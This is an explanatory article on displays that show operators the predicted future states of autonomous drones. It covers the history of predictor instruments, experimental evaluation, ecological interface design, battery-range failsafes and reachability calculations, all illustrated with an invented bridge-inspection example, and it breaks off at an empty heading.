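# Displays that show drone operators the possible future states of an autonomous drone

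## What is a predicted-state display, and why would a drone operator need one?

A predicted-state display shows a vehicle's operator one or more future states of the vehicle, computed from its present state. Engineers proposed the first ones in the 1950s for vehicles that people steered by hand, and a simple modern version is the line that runs ahead of the aircraft symbol on a cockpit map. The same idea now applies to drones that fly themselves. The operator, who is the person responsible for the drone, may not steer it at all but has to judge from a distance whether to let it continue.

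In this invented example, a drone is inspecting a long road bridge over an estuary. The operator sits in a van 1,200 metres away and cannot see the drone. It has three piers left to photograph and 60 per cent of its charge remaining, and it is due to fly straight back to the van afterwards. The wind then rises, blowing from the van towards the bridge, and the operator must decide whether to let the drone continue.

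An ordinary map display shows position, speed and battery charge, but the operator has to work out in their head whether the drone can get home. Suppose the drone flies at 12 metres per second through the air, uses 4 per cent of its charge per minute, and needs 10 per cent for each pier. In a headwind of 3 metres per second, it returns at 9 metres per second over the ground, takes a little over two minutes, and lands with about 21 per cent left. In a headwind of 8 metres per second, the return takes five minutes and the drone lands with 10 per cent. In a headwind of 10 metres per second, it makes only 2 metres per second over the ground. The return would then take ten minutes and 40 per cent of the charge, which is more than the drone has left, so it comes down in the water. An operator who is also watching the camera picture could easily miss that the small rise in wind from 8 to 10 metres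 per second doubles the time needed to get home.

A fail-safe offers only limited help. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes the usual one: the autopilot sends the drone back to its launch point when the charge falls below a preset level or the signal drops out. If that level is 25 per cent, the drone has about six minutes of flight left in the strongest of these winds, enough to cover 750 of the 1,200 metres back to the launch point.

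### Three kinds of prediction

A few terms make the problem easier to state. The *state* of the drone is the set of variables that describe it at one moment, such as position, velocity, charge and current task. An *outcome* is a future state or result that matters to the operator: a collision, a finished pier, the charge left at landing. The *prediction horizon* is how far ahead in time the display predicts. An autonomous drone picks its actions by some rule that takes in the state and returns an action, and researchers call that rule its *policy*. Write s(t) for the state at step t, π for the policy and w(t) for the wind at that step. A simulator then computes the next state as

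s(t+1) = f( s(t), π(s(t)), w(t) )

where f is a model of how the drone moves and drains its battery. Repeating the step from the present state to the horizon gives one *rollout*, a single simulated run. Gusts are random, so a second rollout from the same state can end differently.

The simplest forecast is a *path prediction*, the single path the drone will follow if the present control or plan continues. Say a gust at the bridge pushes the drone at half a metre per second towards a column four metres away. If nothing changes, it will touch the column in eight seconds. A display with a ten-second horizon would show the collision, but a five-second horizon would be too short to include it. However, the drone's own controller will probably correct the drift within a second or two, so the predicted collision could be a false alarm even if the path was calculated correctly.

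A *capability prediction* shows the boundary of every state the vehicle could reach within the horizon, whatever commands follow. Mathematically, the states inside that boundary are called the *reachable set*. With 60 per cent of its charge, the drone can fly for fifteen minutes. In a wind of 10 metres per second, that takes it 1,800 metres upwind (and almost 20 kilometres downwind), so the van is within reach. The upwind limit shrinks to 1,500 metres after one more pier and to 1,200 metres, exactly the distance to the van, after two. After three it is 900 metres, and no pilot could bring the drone back to the van. The operator can read a deadline from this, because the drone can return with charge to spare after one more pier but with none to spare after a second. The prediction does not show whether the drone will actually turn back in time.

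For that, the operator needs an *outcome distribution*, which records how often each outcome occurs over many rollouts of the drone's own policy. Suppose a computer runs 200 rollouts with varying winds. The drone finishes all three piers and lands at the van in 124 of them (62 per cent), turns back with piers unfinished in 50 (25 per cent), and runs out of charge over the water in 26 (13 per cent). The drone could have reached the van from the start of all 26 of those runs. It was lost because its policy kept it out too long, which a capability prediction cannot reveal. However, the 13 per cent figure does not show that recalling the drone now would save it, and it is only as accurate as the wind model and simulated policy behind it.

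### From submarines to cockpit maps

Path prediction came first, and some of its earliest uses were in vehicles that respond slowly to their controls. A submarine or a large tanker keeps responding long after the helmsman has moved the control, so the helmsman may not see a mistake until there is little time to correct it. Remote control over a long distance causes a similar problem because the signal takes time to travel. By the early 1960s, several researchers had proposed using predicted paths to drive robot vehicles on the Moon from Earth.

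The method goes back to 1953, when H. Ziebolz and H. M. Paynter proposed a computer that works on two time scales. One model keeps pace with the real system, and a second runs much faster to forecast where the system is going. According to Clark, Banks and colleagues in *Advanced Display Concepts in Nuclear Control Rooms*, Ziebolz and Paynter meant the forecast for an automatic controller. C. R. Kelley gave it to a human operator instead, and presented this "predictor instrument" at a conference in 1958. In Kelley's worked example, sensors feed the vehicle's present state into a model that runs 500 times faster than real time and restarts 50 times a second. Each run lasts a fiftieth of a second, so it covers the next ten seconds. The model also needs an assumption about what the operator will do during that time.

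Different assumptions produce different displays. Sperry Gyroscope Company's *Research in Predictive Instrumentation for Manual Control* (1963), sponsored by the US Navy and Army, put several curves on one screen: the path with the stick held where it was or returned to centre, and the paths with the stick hard left and hard right. The two outer curves showed the pilot the limits of control, making them a rough capability prediction. The Sperry engineers also reasoned that a one-second forecast is useless if the vehicle takes two seconds to respond, and that a forecast extending past the time available for the manoeuvre has no practical value.

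Warner (1969), in *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, classified predictive displays by the control input that the fast model assumes. The model may assume the operator's present input, a hypothetical change of input, or a trial input that the operator tests on the model before sending it to the vehicle. In the fourth type, supervisory prediction, the vehicle flies automatically and the predictor contains a fast copy of the automatic controller. Warner warned that where a minute of flight normally takes many control changes, a one-minute forecast that assumes a fixed control input is unrealistic and may mislead. This warning is relevant to drones. Warner also ran a laboratory experiment in which people had to bring a simple moving system to rest at a target. With a prediction on the screen, they timed their control changes with consistent accuracy. Without one, their results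 varied more and generally got worse the further ahead they had to predict in their heads.

Aircraft displays then adopted predictions of this sort. *Flight Experiments To Improve Terminal Area Operations* (Salmirs and Morello, 1978) reports that the electronic map in NASA's experimental Boeing 737 already included predicted position and altitude. Today's cockpit predictions are modest, with stated limits. *Turn Rate Indicator* (2026), from a manual by the avionics maker Garmin, describes a magenta line whose end marks the heading six seconds ahead if the turn continues at its present rate. Above four degrees per second, an arrowhead appears on the line and the prediction no longer holds. Garmin's *Airspeed Indicator* describes a similar six-second line for speed. *Track Vector* (2026), also from Garmin, describes a line on the map that the pilot can set to look from 30 seconds to five minutes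 ahead. At 30 and 60 seconds the line follows a turn through up to 90 degrees, but at two and five minutes it is always straight, presumably because few turns last that long.

### From steering to supervising

Nearly all of these instruments were for people controlling the vehicle by hand. A path prediction suits a pilot well because it assumes the stick will stay where it is, and the pilot decides whether it does. Someone supervising an autonomous drone doesn't have this inside knowledge of what the drone will do next.

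*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of a supervisor's jobs: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. The operator at the bridge has done the first two and is now monitoring the drone in case it becomes necessary to intervene. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang call this arrangement "human-on-the-loop". The system makes and carries out its own decisions, and the person steps in by changing the plan, overriding a decision or taking control for a while. The information the person most lacks is what the drone will decide. Warner's supervisory prediction offered the remedy in principle by putting a copy of the controller inside the predictor. One fast run of that copy is enough if the control law is fixed and the air is steady. But when the drone's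 policy reacts to gusts and camera images, one run shows only one of many possible futures, so the display needs an outcome distribution.

Researchers call what the operator needs to know *situation awareness*. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang list the three levels that Mica Endsley set out in 1995. Later models of what an autonomous agent should disclose also build on these levels. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of the situation, such as a wind of 10 metres per second and a charge of 60 per cent. Level 2 is understanding what they mean, in this case that the drone must fly home against the wind and that each pier leaves less charge to spare. Level 3 is projecting what comes next, in this case that after two more piers the drone will barely be able to get back.

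Predicted-state displays support Level 3 by doing the calculation for the operator, but the operator still has to notice what is happening and needs the first two levels for that. Someone who reads "13 per cent chance of loss" without having noticed that the wind had picked up cannot explain the number, and will struggle to spot that the computer is using this morning's wind data.

### How experimenters test these displays

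Most tests take place in simulators, where people perform the same task with and without the prediction. In *Pilot Performance During a Simulated Standard Instrument Procedure Turn* (Kreifeldt and Wempe, 1973), for example, six airline pilots flew a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, in crosswinds of zero, 10 and 20 per cent of the aircraft's speed. The map showed a line marking the predicted ground track for the next 30 seconds on one test day but not the other, and the researchers balanced the order across pilots. They scored each flight by its root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared distance from the intended path, which weights large departures heavily.

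Without the line, the average sideways error was 286 feet in still air and 343 feet in the strongest wind. With it, the errors were 149 and 143 feet, so the wind no longer made a visible difference. In the strongest wind, the average altitude error also fell from 29 feet to 14, although the line did not show predicted altitude. Kreifeldt and Wempe attribute this partly to the easier horizontal task, which left pilots more attention for altitude. These averages come from five pilots. The researchers excluded a sixth who had made some extremely large errors without the predictor, which probably reduced the reported advantage. A more serious limitation for drones is that the wind was constant and the prediction equations contained its exact value, whereas the computer at the bridge has only an estimate.

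Whether a predictor display appears to help can depend on which kind of performance the experimenter measures. Clark and colleagues describe an early trial that compared four displays for manoeuvring a submarine. Tracking error did not differ between them, but the predictor display was clearly better when the crew had to avoid a homing torpedo. Warner advised judging the person and machine together by how well they achieve the mission's goal. For the bridge mission, that would mean measuring how many piers were photographed and how many drones were recovered.

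Other measures assess the operator. To test situation awareness, the experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the screen and asks questions whose answers can be checked against the simulator's data. A question such as "How much charge will be left at landing?" tests projection directly. For workload, participants usually fill in a rating form. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, among other things. Some experimenters add a second task and measure how much performance on it drops. Kreifeldt and Wempe used neither workload measure, but they recorded how much the pilots moved the stick, and noticed that without the predictor the pilots leaned towards the screen and raised their shoulders. Pilots also reported problems on a questionnaire that error scores would not have shown. One wanted the predicted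 line cut to a quarter of its length, and another found it disturbing at first that the line whipped about after large control movements.

Trust ratings are also opinions. Participants state, typically on a numbered scale, how far they trust the drone or its display. Reliance is whether they actually let the drone continue, accept its advice or take over. Trust and reliance can differ, and relying more is an improvement only when the machine is right. Chen and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Manzey and others in which an automated aid for diagnosing faults improved performance overall, yet about half of the participants followed it when its diagnosis was wrong, an error researchers call automation bias. A high trust score from those participants would not have been evidence that the aid was good.

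A display can get a higher trust rating and still lead to worse decisions, as a hypothetical comparison shows. Suppose operators supervise 50 flights with each of two displays, and in each set the drone would complete 40 flights and be lost on 10 if nobody intervened. With the first display, operators let every flight continue, rate their trust in the drone at six out of seven, and lose ten drones. With the second, they recall eight flights that would have ended in a loss and four that would have succeeded, rate their trust at five, and lose two drones. The second display has the lower rating but much better *calibrated reliance*, meaning that operators rely on the drone when it is likely to succeed and intervene when it is not. To measure this, an experimenter has to count interventions separately for flights that would have succeeded and flights that would not. This can be done in a simulator,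 where a recalled flight can be rerun without the recall, but in the field nobody learns how that flight would have ended.

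## How do designers decide which outcomes the display must show?

Even a few seconds of flight have too many possible futures to draw. If the drone at the bridge could choose among five manoeuvres every second, it could fly almost ten million different sequences in the next ten seconds (5¹⁰ = 9,765,625), even without counting the effects of gusts. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, met this problem when designing displays for pilots and air traffic controllers. If the control input can vary freely over time, every future moment adds another dimension, and no screen can show the result. They simplified the problem by assuming that pilots turn at the customary bank angle of 25 to 30 degrees. The display then only has to show what follows from each choice of heading and speed.

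A designer has to choose the outcome variables, the prediction horizon and the causes of variation to include, such as the operator's commands, the drone's own choices, the wind, other traffic or faults. Leaving one out can make the display wrong. The first version of a Delft display for keeping aircraft apart assumed that an aircraft turns instantly. A pilot who picked a heading just outside the marked danger zone could still end up in a conflict, because the real turn took time. The designers later added the turn to the calculation.

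Designers can reasonably start with the operator's decisions. They can leave out any outcome that, whatever its value, would not change what the operator does.

### What operators of unmanned systems reported

For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts over four months in 2012. Twenty-two had worked as vehicle operators, 19 as sensor operators and 11 as mission commanders, and many had held more than one role. Their aircraft included the MQ-9 Reaper and the much smaller ScanEagle.

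The interviewers began with a draft table of tasks, which six of the experts helped them revise. It had a row for each role and a column for each step of the work: monitoring, detecting a problem, assessing it and deciding what to do. The vehicle operator's possible decisions included continuing with the plan, manoeuvring locally, building a new flight path and returning to base. Next, 13 experts from a commercial drone company marked how far people or automation handled each task at the time, and how they would divide the work in about 20 years. Finally, eight trainers from a US Air Force facility discussed what information a supervisor would need from software that detects problems.

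The 13 company experts classified most current tasks, including all of the mission commander's, as done entirely by people. They wanted automation to help mainly with detecting and assessing problems, and expected people to stay more involved in deciding. The existing interfaces gave particularly little help with assessing problems. An alert showed that a value was out of range, but not why, how urgent the problem was, what it meant for the mission or whether it would clear up without any action.

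Reaper pilots received an alert when the aircraft was not close to its assigned altitude. In one flight mode, the aircraft temporarily stopped holding its altitude and later corrected itself, so the pilot did not need to act. The same alert appeared when the pilot had not pushed the speed lever fully forward, in which case the aircraft would not correct itself. To tell the two cases apart, the pilot had to look up other information on separate screens. Operators also wrote starting values on their screens with dry-erase markers to see how the readings had changed.

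Cook and Smallman concluded that such displays lead operators to react to problems only after they appear, although operators need to see a deviation early enough to correct it. The trainers wanted a problem's type and severity to stay visible, but were willing to look up details such as exactly how long it would last.

These interviews are good evidence of what was wrong with the displays of 2012, but weaker evidence of what the supervisor of an autonomous drone needs, because the experts were imagining a job that nobody yet had. The study also left out planning, take-off and landing.

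The interviewers deliberately asked about tasks and information rather than which display formats people liked. Their companion paper, Smallman and Cook (2013), *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*, explains this choice by citing earlier experiments in which both novices and experts preferred realistic three-dimensional aircraft icons but identified aircraft faster and more accurately with plainer symbols.

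### Drawing the limits

Interviews mostly bring out problems that people have already met. *Ecological interface design* starts from the system being controlled and its surroundings, so designers can use it for a job that does not exist yet. Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed the method, and its early uses were in process control, such as in power stations and refineries. The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who studied how animals and people see what their surroundings allow them to do. For a car driver, Gibson described a "field of safe travel", the area ahead that the car can enter without hitting anything. If the car's stopping distance is longer than that field, the driver has to brake.

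An ecological display draws the limits that physics and the task impose, so that the operator can see what the drone can do within them. A driver can see most of these limits through the windscreen, but a drone operator cannot see how far the battery will carry the drone against the wind. A capability prediction covers the physical limits, and the task adds others, such as a rule that the drone must land with at least 10 per cent of its charge.

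To find the limits, the designer draws up an *abstraction hierarchy*, a description of the same system at five levels. For the bridge inspection it might run as follows:

1. *Functional purpose* is what the system is for: photographing the piers and recovering the drone undamaged.
2. *Abstract function* covers the principles that decide whether the purpose can succeed, such as the balance between charge available and charge needed, and the separation between drone and bridge.
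3. *Generalised function* covers the activities involved: hovering at a pier, avoiding the columns and flying home.
4. *Physical function* is what the equipment and surroundings can do. The battery gives a certain range, the motors a certain top speed, and the columns block the way.
5. *Physical form* is the location and present condition of each thing, including the battery reading and the wind speed.

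A higher level explains why something matters, and a lower level explains how it comes about. Battery charge matters because it determines the drone's range, and range matters because the drone has to fly home for the operator to get it back. Most displays show the charge and leave the operator to work out the range and whether the drone can get home.

*An Ecological Approach to the Supervisory Control of UAV Swarms* (Fuchs, Borst and colleagues, 2014) used a shortened hierarchy to check a ground station for four survey drones. The station showed battery voltage, which is a poor guide to remaining charge, and omitted wind and range. It also showed the future route of only one drone at a time. The redesigned map coloured a waypoint white if the drone could reach it and return to base, yellow if it could reach it but not return, and red if it could not reach it. Shading marked the ground that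 the drones' sensors would cover.

Ten people then used the new map in five scenarios, some with battery or wind problems, and rated 11 display elements for usefulness. They rated the predicted coverage and the colouring of waypoints and route lines highly, but found most of the others not useful. The colours alerted them to a problem, and they used the shading to work out a solution. Everyone flew with the new map, so the test does not show that it was better than the old one. The results suggest that people prefer to work with outcomes close to the mission's purpose and have less use for the underlying readings.

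The hierarchy does not specify which variables to use. Van Paassen and colleagues found that the choice affects which limits a designer notices. The limits on an aircraft's speed and altitude, the obvious variables, are complicated. Energy is simpler because the throttle changes the total and the stick divides it between altitude and speed.

For the bridge, the most useful single variable is probably the charge left on landing at the van:

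M = B − 10n − 4T, where T = d / (60(v − w))

Here B is the present charge in per cent, n is the number of piers the drone photographs before leaving, and T is the time home in minutes. The distance d is in metres, and the airspeed v and headwind w are in metres per second. The predicted charge at landing combines the battery, distance, wind and plan in one number. With the figures given earlier and a headwind of 10 metres per second, the drone would land with 20 per cent if it left now, 10 per cent after one more pier and nothing after two.

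### Examples from unmanned vehicles

Kilgore and Voshell (2014), in *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems*, applied the method to mixed teams of naval vehicles. Their fuel display serves much the same purpose as the formula. Each segment of a bar shows the fuel that one leg of the mission will use, and a red line marks the required reserve. If the operator adds an unplanned task, extra segments show its fuel and whether the total now cuts into the reserve. The bar also updates when the operator changes the altitude or speed of a leg, so the operator can test whether flying slower would save enough fuel.

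A second display marks time limits on a mission timeline, which can show delays that a map of the proposed routes would not. Suppose software proposes sending one of two vehicles to a new target. The timeline might show that the first, if diverted, would reach its original target late but still within the permitted window. The second would miss its window and delay another vehicle that was due to work with it.

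Kilgore and Voshell's display for a lost radio link predicts the behaviour of the drone itself, which is a simple form of Warner's supervisory prediction. It marks where the link failed and draws the route that the drone's stored instructions will make it take to an emergency landing site, whereas a conventional display may only change a label from "active" to "lost". It also estimates how far the drone has got and shows where it would turn if the link came back.

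The designers also limited clutter by showing details only when a decision is due. If a planned route will take an aircraft out of range of its emergency landing site, the display puts a small mark across the route where that will happen. The mark grows as the aircraft approaches, and the display then recommends another site.

Kilgore and Voshell had not yet formally evaluated these designs, so the designs show how the method works but don't prove that it helps operators do better. *Ecological Interface for Collaboration of Multiple UAVs in Remote Areas* (2016) reports a later test in which participants supervising several drones had separation conflicts and lost communications. The researchers took this as a sign that their interface lacked elements for endurance and separation.

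### Choosing for the bridge

The operator at the bridge can let the drone continue, reposition it, call it back or land it somewhere else. Suppose the alternative landing site is a patch of level ground at the end of the bridge, 400 metres from the drone and directly across the wind. The drone must point partly upwind to stay on course, which reduces its ground speed to √(12² − 10²), about 6.6 metres per second. The flight would take a minute and use 4 per cent of its charge.

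| Decision | Outcome that would change it | Horizon needed | What the display can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to the next pier | Charge on landing at the van if the drone does one more pier | 12.5 minutes (2.5 at the pier and 10 flying home) | The exact path around the pier |
| Reposition | Contact with a column | About 10 seconds | Battery charge and the route home |
| Return now | Charge on landing at the van if the drone leaves at once | 10 minutes | Normal motor readings and small movements at the pier |
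| Land elsewhere | Whether the drone can reach safe ground, and with how much charge | 1 minute, plus the descent | Progress on the remaining piers |

The prediction horizon must allow time for the operator to notice the problem and respond, and for the drone to manoeuvre. If the operator takes five seconds to send a command and the drone takes two to react, the display must warn of contact at least seven seconds ahead. In the earlier example, the drone's drift towards the column leaves eight seconds, which is only just enough. The flight home needs a horizon about 60 times longer.

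Short and long time spans need separate predictions. Van Paassen and colleagues note that a pilot avoiding a collision generally ignores fuel, while someone planning hours ahead cannot know the detailed paths of other aircraft. They also noted that designers had generally built each ecological display for one time span and had yet to design an integrated display covering several. The bridge operator's display could show a close view of the drone and column for the next ten seconds, and a separate charge bar for the flight home.

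The designer can decide which causes of variation to include by changing each one within a plausible range and checking whether the operator's decision changes. Suppose a drone inspecting a bridge must land with at least 10 per cent of its battery charge. After two more piers, it would land with 20 per cent in a headwind of 8 metres per second but with no charge in a headwind of 10, so the model must include wind. The drone's own choices may also matter. If it repeats blurred photographs and uses 15 per cent at the next pier instead of 10, it will land with 5 per cent, which is below the required reserve. A small boat passing under the bridge will rarely affect the charge at landing, so the charge forecast can ignore it.

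Faults need different treatment because nobody can usefully predict the minute a motor will fail. The display can instead show what the drone could still do after a fault, as Kilgore and Voshell's landing-site mark does. At the bridge, the map would always show the level ground where the drone could land, even when nothing is wrong.

The display can hide everything else until the operator asks for it. However, the wind speed used in the forecast should remain easy to find. Participants in Fuchs and colleagues' study had little use for a wind symbol, but the simulated wind was constant and the forecast used it. At a real bridge, the forecast's wind speed may be out of date.

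### Limits or advice

One objection to showing limits is that it leaves the operator too much to work out. Someone watching a camera picture, a charge bar and a map of landing sites might be better off with a "return now" message. Smallman and Cook similarly argue that displays built on elaborate analysis of the work have paid less attention to what people can easily see and remember. They were promoting their own rival design, but the concern is reasonable. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, also pass on a warning that too much information, or the wrong kind, is counterproductive.

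The choice depends largely on how much of the calculation the display does for the operator. Cha and colleagues list the principle that a good prediction replaces hard mental work with something the operator can see. A display that gives wind, distance and charge separately doesn't do this, because the operator must still work out how much charge will be left at landing. A bar showing 10 per cent at landing, next to a line marking the 10 per cent reserve, leaves the operator little to calculate.

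A display that only gives advice can fail in situations the designer did not foresee. Suppose the software at the bridge lists only one landing place, the van. After three piers the drone has 30 per cent of its charge, but it needs 40 per cent to get back. If it followed an instruction to return, it would come down in the water. An operator who can see how far the drone can fly will notice that the level ground is well within range and can land there with 26 per cent left, less whatever the descent uses.

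Fuchs and colleagues offer some support for this argument. Their participants could move or delete waypoints freely, and the researchers report that the display encouraged creative solutions where fixed procedures would not work. This evidence is weak because the study had only ten participants and no comparison group. Later experiments with ships and remotely piloted aircraft compare limits and advice more directly.

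The two can also appear together, as when Kilgore and Voshell's display recommends a new landing site at the point where the old one goes out of range. The time available should influence the balance. If the drone will touch a column in eight seconds, an instruction or an automatic stop makes more sense than a diagram to interpret. The operator has minutes to think about the decision to fly home, and may know about something the software has no data on, such as a maintenance crew that has just parked on the level ground.

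## How is the set of possible future states calculated?

A computer has to calculate the boundary of the ground a drone could still reach before a display can mark it. A formula from school physics is enough for simple motion, but wind, obstacles and more realistic dynamics require numerical methods. Some of these methods find a boundary that holds in the worst case, while others simulate many flights and count how often each outcome occurs.

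### A drone with limited acceleration

Write x for the drone's state, u for the command it receives, and f for the rule that gives the state's rate of change. The reachable set after time t is

R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) = x₀, dx/ds = f(x(s), u(s)), u(s) ∈ U for 0 ≤ s ≤ t }

where x₀ is the present state and U contains every command the drone can carry out. In words, take every allowed sequence of commands and collect the states in which the drone would end up.

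Suppose the drone can accelerate in any horizontal direction by at most a, and treat the command u as the acceleration itself. From position p and velocity v, the drone's position after time t is

p(t) = p + vt + ∫₀ᵗ (t − s) u(s) ds

The first two terms give the drone's position if it doesn't accelerate. The factor (t − s) appears because earlier acceleration has more time to affect the position. The integral is largest when the drone accelerates at its maximum rate in one direction throughout, which puts it ½at² away from p + vt. A weaker constant acceleration can take it to any closer point, so the reachable positions fill a disc centred at p + vt with radius ½at².

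For a drone flying at 15 m/s with an acceleration limit of 5 m/s², the calculated disc of possible positions after two seconds is centred 30 metres ahead, with a radius of 10 metres. Full braking would put the drone 20 metres ahead, and full acceleration 40 metres. The disc is slightly too large because a multicopter needs a moment to tilt before it can accelerate and may hit its top speed before reaching the far edge.

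The disc shows positions but not velocities, so it can make a collision look avoidable when it isn't. Suppose a wall crosses the drone's path 21 metres ahead. The disc shows that the drone could be 20 metres ahead after two seconds, just short of the wall. However, it would still be moving at 5 metres per second and would hit the wall a fraction of a second later. The drone's stopping distance is v²/2a, or 22.5 metres, and stopping takes three seconds. A collision display for this drone therefore has to cover at least the next three seconds.

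A slow radio link adds to the stopping distance. If the operator's command takes half a second to arrive, the drone flies another 7.5 metres before it starts to brake, so it needs 30 metres of clear space when the operator presses the button. The delay also leaves only 1.5 seconds of acceleration within the two-second period, so the radius of the disc falls from 10 metres to 5.6.

### Possible and guaranteed states

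Now suppose the wind can push the drone with an unknown acceleration of up to 1 m/s² in any direction. If the wind pushes the same way as the drone's motors, the total acceleration can reach 6 m/s², so after two seconds the drone could be anywhere within 12 metres of the disc's centre. If the wind pushes against the motors, the total can fall to 4 m/s². The drone can therefore reach any point within 8 metres of the centre whatever the wind does, provided it senses the push and corrects for it at once. Whether it can reach a point between 8 and 12 metres from the centre depends on the wind.

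A display that warns of collisions needs to show the 12-metre disc. On the 8-metre disc, a person standing 11 metres from the centre would appear to be out of the drone's way, although a gust could carry the drone there. The display needs to show the 8-metre disc for places the drone has to reach, such as an emergency landing pad, because a pad 11 metres from the centre would appear within reach on the larger disc and the drone might miss it.

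The stopping distance needs the same caution. When the wind pushes the drone towards the wall, the drone may be able to brake at only 4 m/s², in which case it needs 28.1 metres to stop. The link delay increases this to 35.6 metres if the drone holds its speed until the command arrives.

### The range for getting home

Over several minutes, acceleration hardly matters, and how far the drone can fly depends on battery charge, airspeed and wind. Suppose the same drone has eight minutes of flight left after setting aside a reserve. At an airspeed of 15 metres per second, it can return from 7.2 kilometres away in still air. Against a headwind of 8 metres per second, its ground speed is 7 metres per second and it can return from only 3.4 kilometres. With the same wind behind it, it can return from 11 kilometres.

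The area from which the drone can return is a circle with a radius of 7.2 kilometres, centred 3.8 kilometres upwind of home. A circle of the same size centred on home would extend almost 4 kilometres too far downwind, into an area from which the drone could not get back.

Current drones make a version of this calculation for one point, the drone's present position. The open-source autopilot PX4 estimates the time needed to fly the return route, including the climb, descent and landing, according to its documentation page *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. It then multiplies this time by a safety factor and adds a fixed margin. When the battery's remaining flight time falls to this total, PX4 either advises the operator to return or starts the return itself, depending on the settings. PX4 does not cancel a return it has started, even if the estimate improves on the way.

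A safety margin does not make up for ignoring the wind. With a factor of 1.2 and a margin of 60 seconds (invented settings), a drone 3 kilometres from home in still air needs 200 seconds to return and would turn back with 300 seconds of flight left. In the 8 m/s headwind, the return takes 429 seconds, so an estimate that assumed still air would trigger it more than two minutes too late.

Manufacturers deal with wind in different ways. AirData's *The remaining battery is only enough for RTH. Return home now* explains a warning that drones calculate from factors including their distance and altitude, and advises pilots to allow extra time for wind. Wingtra's mapping drones also have wind limits. According to Wingtra's *Failsafe scenarios*, the drone issues a warning when the wind stays above 8 metres per second for more than 10 seconds, and flies home if it exceeds 12 metres per second for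 30 seconds.

The app for the Mavic Pro, a small camera drone that DJI launched in 2016, has a battery bar that marks the predicted power needed to return home. According to DJI's user manual, the software adjusts the bar's warning thresholds to the drone's altitude and distance. When the charge runs low, the drone starts home after a ten-second countdown unless the operator responds. If it has only enough charge left to descend, it lands where it is. The bar helps the operator decide whether to return now, but it does not show which other places the drone could visit first and still get home.

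### Working backwards from a collision

The disc formula ignores obstacles, which make it harder to work out whether the drone can still avoid a collision. If the obstacle is a bridge column rather than a wall, the drone can swerve as well as brake. Suppose it has to move 2.5 metres sideways to clear the column. At full sideways acceleration this takes one second, during which the drone flies 15 metres forward. From 20 metres away, it can still steer round the column, although it can no longer stop in time. To show that a collision is unavoidable, a computer has to rule out every manoeuvre that might avoid it.

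The general method is *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*. It starts from the states that count as failures, such as contact with a column, and works backwards to find every earlier state from which the drone could not avoid them. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents the calculation as a game in which one player chooses the drone's commands to keep it out of the failure states, and the other chooses the disturbance, such as the wind, to push it into them. The game covers the worst possible wind, and a drone that can avoid failure in that wind can avoid it in any other wind within the same limits.

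The computer first needs a function ℓ(x) that gives the distance from the drone to the nearest obstacle, with negative values inside an obstacle. It then calculates a *value function* V(x, t), the smallest distance the drone will have from any obstacle between time t and the horizon if the drone does its best and the wind does its worst. V satisfies

min{ ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d), ℓ(x) − V } = 0

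where d is the disturbance. The gradient ∇V gives the direction in which the clearance improves fastest, and its product with f is the rate at which the clearance changes as the drone moves. The max and min select the best command and the worst wind. The last term ensures that V is never larger than the present clearance. At the horizon no time is left for anything to change, so V equals ℓ there, and the computer steps back from that point to the present.

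For a drone flying straight at a wide wall, the solution turns out to be simple. If x is the distance to the wall and v the speed towards it, then over any horizon long enough for the drone to stop,

V = x − v²/2a

From 30 metres at 15 metres per second, V is 7.5, so the drone can stop 7.5 metres short. From 21 metres, V is −1.5 and a collision is unavoidable. At the boundary, where V = 0, the distance equals the stopping distance calculated earlier. With the 1 m/s² wind, the formula uses a braking acceleration of 4 m/s² instead of 5, so V at 30 metres falls to 1.9. The method also gives the best command in each state, which an automatic system can apply when the drone reaches the boundary.

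Bansal and colleagues distinguish the states that lead to a failure at exactly the end of the horizon from the states that lead to one at any time before then. They call the second group a *reachable tube*. A collision warning has to use the tube, because otherwise a drone whose calculated path goes through a column and out the other side within the horizon would count as safe.

### The cost of more state variables

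For most drones no simple solution exists, so the computer stores V at the points of a grid with one dimension for each state variable. With 100 values per variable, the number of points grows as follows.

| State variables | What they could describe | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Distance to a wall and speed towards it | 10,000 |
| 4 | Horizontal position and velocity | 100 million |
| 6 | Position and velocity in three dimensions | 1 trillion |
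| 12 | The same six, plus the drone's tilt, heading and rates of rotation | 10²⁴ |

*A Tree Structure Approach to Reachability Analysis* (2022) puts the usual limit on standard computers at four variables, and *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) puts it at six. The calculation has usually taken minutes to hours, so engineers have run it before the mission and stored the result, which is out of date as soon as the wind or the obstacles change.

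Faster hardware has recently made it possible to repeat small calculations during a flight. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver that runs on graphics processors. It solved a standard three-variable problem, in which one aircraft has to avoid another, in 9 milliseconds with 51 grid values per variable. A four-variable pursuit problem took 16 milliseconds with 31 values per variable and 222 milliseconds with 51. Weekly and Bayen say that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that four variables is the practical limit for their solver.

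They also simulated six quadcopters responding to wildfires in an area 20 kilometres square. Each drone cruised at 20 metres per second in a background wind of 12 metres per second that slowly changed direction, plus a rotating plume of stronger gusts. The solver took 4 milliseconds to map which drone could get to each place first and which places no drone could reach within ten minutes. With the background wind alone, the area a drone could reach in ten minutes would extend 19 kilometres downwind but less than 5 upwind. A display could show such a map to an operator almost unchanged. However, the simulation used only two state variables, assumed the drones could change direction instantly, and gave the solver the exact wind.

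### Cheaper approximations

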